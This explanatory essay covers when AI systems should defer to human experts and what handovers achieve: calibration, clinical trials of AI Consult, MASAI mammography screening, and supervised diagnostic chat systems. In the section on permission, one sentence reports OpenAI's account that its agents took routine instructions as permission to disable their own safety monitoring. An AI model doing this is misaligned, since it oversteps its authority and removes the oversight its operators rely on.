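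CoDoC estimates at which confidence scores the AI has been more accurate than clinicians. It accepts the AI's reading when the score is very low or very high and defers to a clinician when it falls in between. Chow's rule would also reject the middle scores, but CoDoC sets the limits of that range by comparing the AI with clinicians. The range should be wider at a hospital with better radiologists.

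On a large set of past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with arbitration, and clinicians would have needed to read only about a third of the cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil write that it did this "without missing any true positives", but it may still have missed some cancers, though no larger a share than the readers did. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

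CoDoC receives only the AI's score, so it can't distinguish the X-ray with the hidden spot from the one with the pacemaker if both get the same score. The researchers also tested it only on old records. The clinicians who made those readings didn't know that a machine would later pick out the harder cases for them, and they might read differently if they knew. Researchers have since tried similar divisions of labour in working clinics. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms.

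### Experts whose accuracy changes

An expert's error rate can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If a radiologist's error rate rises from 5% to 7% by lunchtime, the system in the first example should stop deferring to her until she recovers.

Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts when it defers based on how far the expert is into her session and whether her recent answers were correct. They compared it with ordinary learning to defer, which treats the expert as equally reliable all day.

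| Task | Measure | Ordinary learning to defer | Adjusting for the expert's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs, with the annotator whose accuracy changed most | Accuracy | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Spotting hate speech, with an expert who gets steadily worse | Accuracy | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Reading chest X-rays over a working week | Chance of ranking an image with a condition above one without it | 79% | 84% |

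The experts in these tests were simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the drift for the X-rays so that differences between the methods would show. They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs. Accuracy improved by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

Most of the improvement on the photographs came from learning the usual pattern of a session. When the researchers withheld all information about whether the expert's recent answers were right, the system lost at most 0.36 points. This suggests that a simple timetable of when people tend to tire could provide much of the benefit. Information about recent answers mattered more when an expert departed from her usual pattern.

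A system that tracks an expert learns whether she was right only about the cases it sends her. If it stops deferring when she is tired, it can't find out that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers.

### How deferral itself can create bias

Which cases a system defers can also change how well people judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only about 3% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When the systems deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of that class. Deferring so many of these images is reasonable for a system with few examples to learn from, but it gives the human reader an unusual mix of cases.

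To see whether the mix matters, the researchers had 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, while the others saw sets in which 90% of the pictures were of one kind.

| Mix of pictures | Smooth galaxies classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% |
| Half smooth | 72% |
| 10% smooth | 79% |

People did worse on whichever kind they saw most. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, the longer the run, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Inattention doesn't explain this result well, since inattentive people tend to miss the rare kind.

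These were members of the public who got no feedback and did not know what mix to expect. Radiologists might cope better, particularly if someone told them how the system chooses cases, as Pesenti and colleagues recommend. Still, a hospital has to measure a radiologist's error rate on the cases the system defers to her, because her error rate on ordinary X-rays may not apply to them.

A system can also inherit bias from the people who label its training data. Mou and colleagues note that the labels in their hate-speech data contain known biases. If the annotators tended to mistake a dialect for abuse, for example, the correct judgments of an expert who understood the dialect would count as errors in training, and the system would learn to consult her less. More data with the same bias would only make the system more confident that she is unreliable.

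### Deferring with advice attached

A system that defers can also give the expert its assessment. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) gives the system three choices: decide alone, leave the case to a radiologist, or leave it to a radiologist who also sees the AI's assessment. The third option isn't always better than the second, because the AI's advice helps radiologists with some conditions and misleads them about others.

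They tested this on 324 chest X-rays that real radiologists had read both with and without the AI's help.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment | 92.3% |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer, with optional guidance | 97.5% |

The system with three choices left 38% of cases to radiologists. Ordinary learning to defer, which Sun and colleagues point out is usually tested with simulated experts, was no better than the AI alone. It beat both the AI and the radiologists on two larger collections of X-rays, but the AI's readings and the effect of its advice were simulated in those tests.

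The gain from guidance is surprisingly large for so few images. The system did just as well when its only input was which of 14 conditions was being assessed, with no information about the particular X-ray. A fixed list might therefore be enough, assigning each condition to the AI, to radiologists alone or to radiologists with advice. The researchers also had to combine up to ten radiologists' readings into one average expert, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work with an individual doctor.

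A language model can give reasons with its guidance. In a pilot study by Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, 20 researchers with biomedical training but no special knowledge of the spine judged findings in spinal scan reports. The study used the 30 findings for which a model's predictions were least certain. For each finding, participants first gave their own answer. If it differed from the model's, they saw the model's probability and its best reason for and against the diagnosis, and could then change their answer.

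All 20 participants became more accurate. They were also better than chance at telling when to defer, as they were more likely to change their answers when the model was right. However, they saw guidance only when they disagreed with the model. As with the rule based on disagreement between doctors and AI systems, the guidance couldn't correct a mistake that both the participant and the model had made. The participants also weren't specialists, who might gain less from the advice.

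### Do language models know how likely they are to be wrong?

The deferral rule requires quite precise estimates. If the system with an 8% chance of error estimated that chance at 5%, deferring to the radiologist with a 5% error rate would appear to have no benefit, and the system would keep a case it should pass on.

The easiest way to get a probability estimate from a language model is to ask for one. Strong and colleagues compared these stated probabilities with ones that a separate small program calculated from the model's internal activity. They used openly available models from 2023 to look for narrowing around the nerves in reports of spinal scans. For the model they had trained for the task, the stated probability of disease differed from the actual rate by 27 percentage points on average, compared with 1 point for the probability calculated from internal activity. Without training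 for the task, a model about five times as large identified disease better than the small one, but its stated probabilities were no better calibrated.

About 95% of the findings in the reports were negative. A probability can't be too low when there is no disease, so underestimates could account for at most about 5 of the 27 points. The stated probabilities must therefore mostly have been too high. A system that applied the rule to probabilities like these would waste clinicians' time on many reports it had read correctly.

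The stated probabilities were more useful for deciding which reports to defer first than for estimating the chance of error. Strong and colleagues had the trained model defer its least certain findings, a few more at a time, and measured its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy averaged 98.8% with stated probabilities and 99.7% with internal ones across all rates of deferral. A good ranking is enough for a clinic that wants to recheck the 5% least certain reports, but a clinic needs the actual chance of error to apply the deferral rule.

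Current models are far more capable, and their calibration may have improved too. The cascades that graded students' work in 2026 suggest that newer models' confidence tracks their errors to some extent, but these cascades also used confidence only to rank cases, which doesn't require good calibration.

Developers who use a commercial model usually can't see its internal activity, but they can compare its stated confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers. If 92% of the answers given with 95% confidence are correct, the deferral rule should use an 8% chance of error for such answers, not 5%. This correction works only while new cases resemble the ones used for the check.

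### When a confidence cut-off makes things worse

A designer might expect a system to be right more often if it acts only when it is more confident. Here is a hypothetical case in which that fails:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 60 | 80% |
| 80–89% | 40 | 90% |

If the system acts on all 100 cases, it is right 84% of the time. If the designer raises the cut-off to 90%, the system defers on the 40 cases it handles best, and its accuracy on the other 60 falls to 80%.

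Doku investigated when this happens, using film recommendations, online shopping and hospital records. A cut-off worked well when the system was uncertain because it had too little data. For instance, a film service has little data on a viewer who has rated three films and much more on one who has rated 300, so the number of ratings is a good guide to how far to trust its recommendations.

The number of ratings a viewer has given is a poor guide to when a film recommendation system should defer if the viewer's circumstances have changed. A viewer who rated 300 horror films before having children may now want cartoons, but the old ratings can still lead the system to recommend horror with high confidence. When Doku trained a system on earlier film ratings and tested it on later ones, raising the minimum number of ratings required for a prediction lowered accuracy as often as declining cases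 at random did. The age of the ratings and the amount of disagreement among several models worked better, though not perfectly.

Some designers instead train a model to recognise exceptional cases and pass those on. Doku found that this didn't last either. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, such models scored 0.71 on their training data and about 0.62 on new data, because different cases had become exceptions.

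When a hospital installs a new scanner or starts to serve a different population, its AI may remain confident because it has seen thousands of X-rays, even though few of them resemble the new ones. Before relying on a confidence cut-off to decide when the AI should defer, the hospital should use recent cases to check that the AI is right more often when it is more confident.

### When should an agent ask its user?

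An AI agent often needs to know what its user wants, and the user is nearly always the best judge of that. Because the user is the expert here and has a close to zero chance of being wrong, the agent should ask when its own chance of misunderstanding, multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, is greater than the harm of interrupting.

Suppose the bakery owner tells an agent to tidy up his customer list, and answering each question takes $2 worth of his time. The agent is 90% sure that he wants old entries deleted rather than archived, but if it wrongly deletes them, he loses $500 worth of orders. The expected loss from guessing is $50, so the agent should ask. It is only 60% sure whether he wants surnames first, but he could fix a mistake in a minute, which is worth $1. The expected loss from guessing is 40 cents, so the agent should just choose. An agent that asked whenever it was less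 than 80% sure would wrongly delete the entries without asking and bother him about the surnames.

How disruptive a question is also depends on when the agent asks it. A question asked before the work starts may take the owner a few seconds to answer. The same question asked after he has gone home could hold up the work until morning, unless the agent can work on something else. If a mistake is easy to undo, the agent can carry on and list its assumptions at the end.

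How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it defers. An agent that asks about surnames in every task would look careful but could still delete the orders without asking. As with doctors who consult often, a developer has to compare the number of questions with what went wrong when the agent didn't ask. The developer could give agents tasks with a known ambiguity and count both the needless questions and the harmful wrong guesses.

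### When the AI is the better judge

Under the rule, not deferring can also be the better choice. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works like a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the results, which come from simulated cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
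|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the very hard cases, the AI erred 17% of the time and the physicians 64%. Deferring to the physicians would add 47 mistakes per 100 cases, so it would not be worthwhile even if consulting them took no time or money. By the same rule, the physicians should ask the AI, as long as the mistakes this prevented outweighed the time and money it took.

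The physicians in the comparison were the wrong experts for such cases, though. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news article, reports TechCrunch's objection that they were internists and general practitioners, whereas a hospital would give cases this hard to specialists or a team. A specialist who was wrong 10% of the time would be worth consulting, because at $10,000 per mistake, the consultation would save an expected $700 per case.

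The averages may also hide cases in which the AI should defer. If it could recognise some of the 17% of cases it gets wrong, it could pass them to a physician, who might do better. A physician can also supply observations. In a simulation, the answer to any question about the patient is already on file, but in a hospital somebody has to notice the rash or feel the abdomen. Even an AI that shouldn't hand over the diagnosis may therefore need to ask a physician what she sees. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish whether patients would fare better.

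Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of real patients whom the emergency department had already treated. Based on what was known when each of 76 patients arrived, the model's diagnosis was exactly or very nearly right 67% of the time, compared with 55% for a physician. The gap is much smaller than in Microsoft's study, and the model worked only from text. But here too, routinely deferring to the physician for accuracy would have led to more mistakes.

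### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not depend on who is allowed to decide. Setting a very high cost for mistakes will make an AI defer on important decisions only if the expert is more accurate. If the AI is more accurate, raising the cost strengthens the rule's case against deferring. With Microsoft's figures for the hardest cases, deferring to the physicians loses an expected $4,700 per case when a mistake costs $10,000, and $47,000 when it costs $100,000.

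An agent therefore has to check whether it has permission before it applies the rule. If the bakery owner asks it to deal with the letter from the chain's lawyers, it can reasonably take that as permission to look up the trademark and draft a reply, but not to accept a settlement. It can then use the rule to decide which of the authorised steps to check with him or with a trademark lawyer.

Agents can misjudge what an instruction covers. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

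Better calibration about the task would not prevent this kind of mistake, because an agent can be right about how to do something that nobody has allowed it to do. Even if the agent is 99% sure that the bakery owner would accept the settlement, it still doesn't have his consent. When it asks him about surnames, he supplies a fact that it could have guessed, but it needs his answer about the settlement to have permission to settle.

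## Do handovers between AI and people improve results?

A rule can specify when an AI system should involve a person, but the result also depends on what that person does next. A doctor may ignore good advice from the AI or follow bad advice, and checking its work takes time that the doctor could spend on other patients. Trials in clinics and screening programmes have begun to measure these effects.

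### A second opinion that nobody has to request

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. In 2024 Penda gave its officers AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check the record of a visit.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that officers had to click a button to get feedback from the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. An officer who felt sure of a wrong diagnosis had little reason to click. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that checks every visit. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes. The officer still makes every decision, but she now sees a green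 tick, a yellow bell that she can open, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before going on.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that without the alert, the boy would have gone home.

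To see how often this happens, Penda and OpenAI gave the new version to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics and compared 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated a sample of the records. After the first month, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits.

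OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians saw only the records, so they could have mistaken fuller notes for better care. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance.

### Too many alerts, too late

In the first month, officers with the tool made 17% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 14% fewer in choosing tests. They also made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but those differences could be due to chance. Officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues without the tool, whose notes the model checked silently.

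Some of the obstacles were technical. In early tests, the tool raised a red alert for so many gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the threshold, because officers who get too many alerts may stop reading them. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Once the tool was in daily use, replies slowed when many officers used it at once, until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

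Penda also had colleagues coach the officers, and managers told each officer how often they left alerts unresolved compared with the others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% for officers without the tool. But among the officers who ignored the most alerts, the rate rose again towards the end of the study.

Even with the relaxed thresholds, about 45% of visits triggered a red alert at first. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, which would mean an interruption for two or three of them. By the end of the study the alert rate had fallen to 35%, so officers seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid an alert.

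The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with a yellow alert, and 21% of those that ended with a green tick. The colours were useful for deciding where to look first, but an officer could not rely on a green tick as proof of a correct diagnosis.

### Better records, but not clearly healthier patients

Korom and colleagues could not tell whether patients benefited, partly because about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial designed to find out whether the same tool, AI Consult, helped patients. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, enrolled 9,691 patients, and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted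 as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care, had received an inappropriate prescription or died.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 of the records without knowing who had used the tool. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. Some of the improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care, since officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. When the researchers checked particular treatments, they found no clear improvement. For example, officers used antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

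Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77).

These results can both be correct because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whatever the officer does, a group with many patients there will look worse. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result:

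| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the AI because most of its patients were at the clinic where treatment fails more often. An adjusted analysis avoids this problem by, in effect, comparing patients at the same clinic.

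The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Its 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" without saying that this was an adjusted reduction in the odds, or that the actual count of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

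The trial is consistent with the earlier finding of fewer errors. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, whereas treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. Most of those errors evidently did no harm that showed within two weeks. If failures fell by the same 13% as treatment errors, the tool would prevent two or three failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's margin of error. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 50% fall in failures.

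Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. His colleague Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began, may also have narrowed the difference between the groups, because some officers in the group without AI Consult may have used it until then and kept the habits they had learned.

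The tool was at least cheap at 4 cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that officers using it saved on antibiotics. The 4 cents doesn't include setting it up or coaching people to use it.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It considered the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49% of cases, mostly so in 42%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The panel then assessed whether the officer had been right to follow the advice or not.

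| What the officer did | Alerts | Justified, according to the panel | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

The officers' main mistake was to use too little of the advice. When they rejected it outright, the panel agreed with them in only 18 of 232 cases. If they had followed every alert in full, they would have corrected 701 unjustified choices and spoiled 104 justified ones. That would have been an improvement unless spoiling a choice did about seven times as much harm as correcting one did good, which is possible if the bad advice was dangerous and the good advice merely helpful.

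The panel may have judged the officers too harshly. An officer may know things that aren't in the record, for example that the patient can't afford a test. Njeri finds the recommendations seldom wrong but helpful only about half the time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, and an officer with other patients waiting could reasonably skip advice that is safe but makes little difference.

Doctors in richer countries may also get little from a good adviser. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one randomised trial of AI help with open-ended diagnosis that met its criteria. In that trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is an old model now, but it scored much higher than the physicians who could consult it.

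### When the advice is wrong

Following every alert makes sense only if the alerts are nearly always right. Qazi and colleagues measured *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

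Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some altered ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The second group also put the correct diagnosis first less often (76% against 91%). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the AI, so the training did not stop them from relying on it.

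The errors affected only half the cases. If the doctors did equally well on the other half, they lost about 28 points on each case with bad advice. But few useful systems are wrong half the time. If the advice were wrong in 4% of cases, the rate at which the Kenyan panel judged the red alerts to be wrong, the same loss per case would lower the average score by about one point. Even a modest benefit from the good advice would outweigh that. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show how large that benefit is or whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone.

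Wrong advice from a person can also lead people to give up a correct answer, as some of the skin pathologists did after seeing a colleague's conflicting diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues did not include a group that received the same errors from a human adviser, so they may have measured the ordinary influence of any plausible second opinion rather than a particular tendency to defer to machines.

The reply is a good one, but the problem can still cause harm. A model can make the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask him. Doctors who expect a jury to blame them for overruling a machine also have a reason to follow it that they don't have with a colleague's informal advice. Sánchez notes that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from small or non-randomised studies, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is in ordinary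 practice.

### One reader or two

AI can also determine how much human attention a case gets. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, an AI system scored each screening mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

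*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Interval cancers* are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. The detection figures come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
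|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. Reading every mammogram once instead of twice would have reduced reading by about 50%, so the 44% reduction suggests that roughly one in nine mammograms still had a second reader.

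The result for interval cancers is less certain. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. This is good evidence that replacing most second readings with AI did not let many more cancers through, but it is not good evidence of a reduction.

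The AI-supported readers found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been detected within two years. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but other women may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how often each happens, because every additional cancer found raises it, whether or not finding that cancer helped the woman. The AI group's interval cancers included fewer large or invasive tumours, which is encouraging, but the numbers were small and none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

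The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI's help in spotting cancers and how much came from its choice of which images needed a second reader. That choice was imperfect. When researchers applied an older version of an AI model to past mammograms, it gave the top score to 87% of cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, most of the interval cancers, which are the easiest to miss, would have gone to a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to 94% of cancers found at screening but did no better on interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the rule stays the same.

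Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. A less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss more.

### Doctors who supervise a conversation

Companies are also testing AI systems that talk to patients under a doctor's supervision. The doctor's workload depends on when the supervision happens.

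In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's AMIE talked to 100 real patients before their clinic visits while a physician followed every conversation live and could stop it. This is a cautious way to begin, but it saves no time, because the physician has to spend as long on each patient as the AI does. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Nobody in the study had to go to an emergency department, so it didn't test whether AMIE can recognise a patient who needs to go.

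A doctor can instead check messages after the patient has received them. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Mo, an assistant in the medical chat service of Alan, a French health insurer that employs most of the researchers. Mo first passed 41% of conversations to people because they concerned insurance or showed signs of mental distress. The researchers offered Mo to patients in about half of the remaining 926 conversations, chosen at random, and 298 patients completed a conversation with it. A general practitioner had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes, and could hide the message and take over the conversation.

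The doctors hid three of 1,265 messages and rated another 45 as poor. They judged 95% of the conversations good or excellent, though they found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one. Patients who used Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who talked only to doctors (4.58 compared with 4.42 out of 5), but only about a fifth of patients gave a rating.

A patient could finish a chat with Mo before the first review was due at fifteen minutes, since Mo typically answered in seconds, patients replied in about a minute, and each conversation had roughly four messages from Mo. The more important safeguard was probably that a doctor had to read the whole conversation and speak to the patient at the end. Lizée and colleagues did not measure whether this arrangement reduced the doctors' work.

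Google's g-AMIE requires a doctor's approval before it gives a patient any individual advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system takes the patient's history but may not suggest a diagnosis or treatment. A second AI agent checks each message and rewrites any that contain individual advice. After taking the history, the system drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A supervising doctor can edit both, then either approve the message or arrange to speak to the patient.

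The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restrictions. g-AMIE followed the ban on giving advice in 90% of its conversations, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 92%, and the doctors in 72%. All three sometimes broke the ban even though a supervisor was always going to take over.

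Supervising g-AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than those of the human history-takers, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

### When the reviewer makes the draft worse

The supervisors in the g-AMIE study had at least five years' experience and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the draft. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing. The supervisors' edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnosis in 12 of the cases drafted by early-career doctors and 10 of those drafted by nurses and assistants.

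We would expect this from the deferral rule, since a reviewer can add most where the first answer is weak. The early-career doctors listed the correct diagnosis first in 53% of cases, the nurses and assistants in 63%, and g-AMIE in 82%. The supervisors were also reading notes about patients they had never met, in an unfamiliar system, so they might do better with practice. Their approval still matters because Vedadi and colleagues designed the system so that a licensed doctor remains accountable for the advice, but a clinic shouldn't assume it also makes the diagnosis more accurate.

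Doctors may also become worse reviewers if they rely on AI every day. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial, AI that pointed out possible growths had raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40% to 55%. In a separate before-and-after study, doctors working *without* AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. If the AI did cause it, doctors who work with such a system gradually lose the skill to catch its mistakes. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI, which would reveal such a loss in time to correct it.
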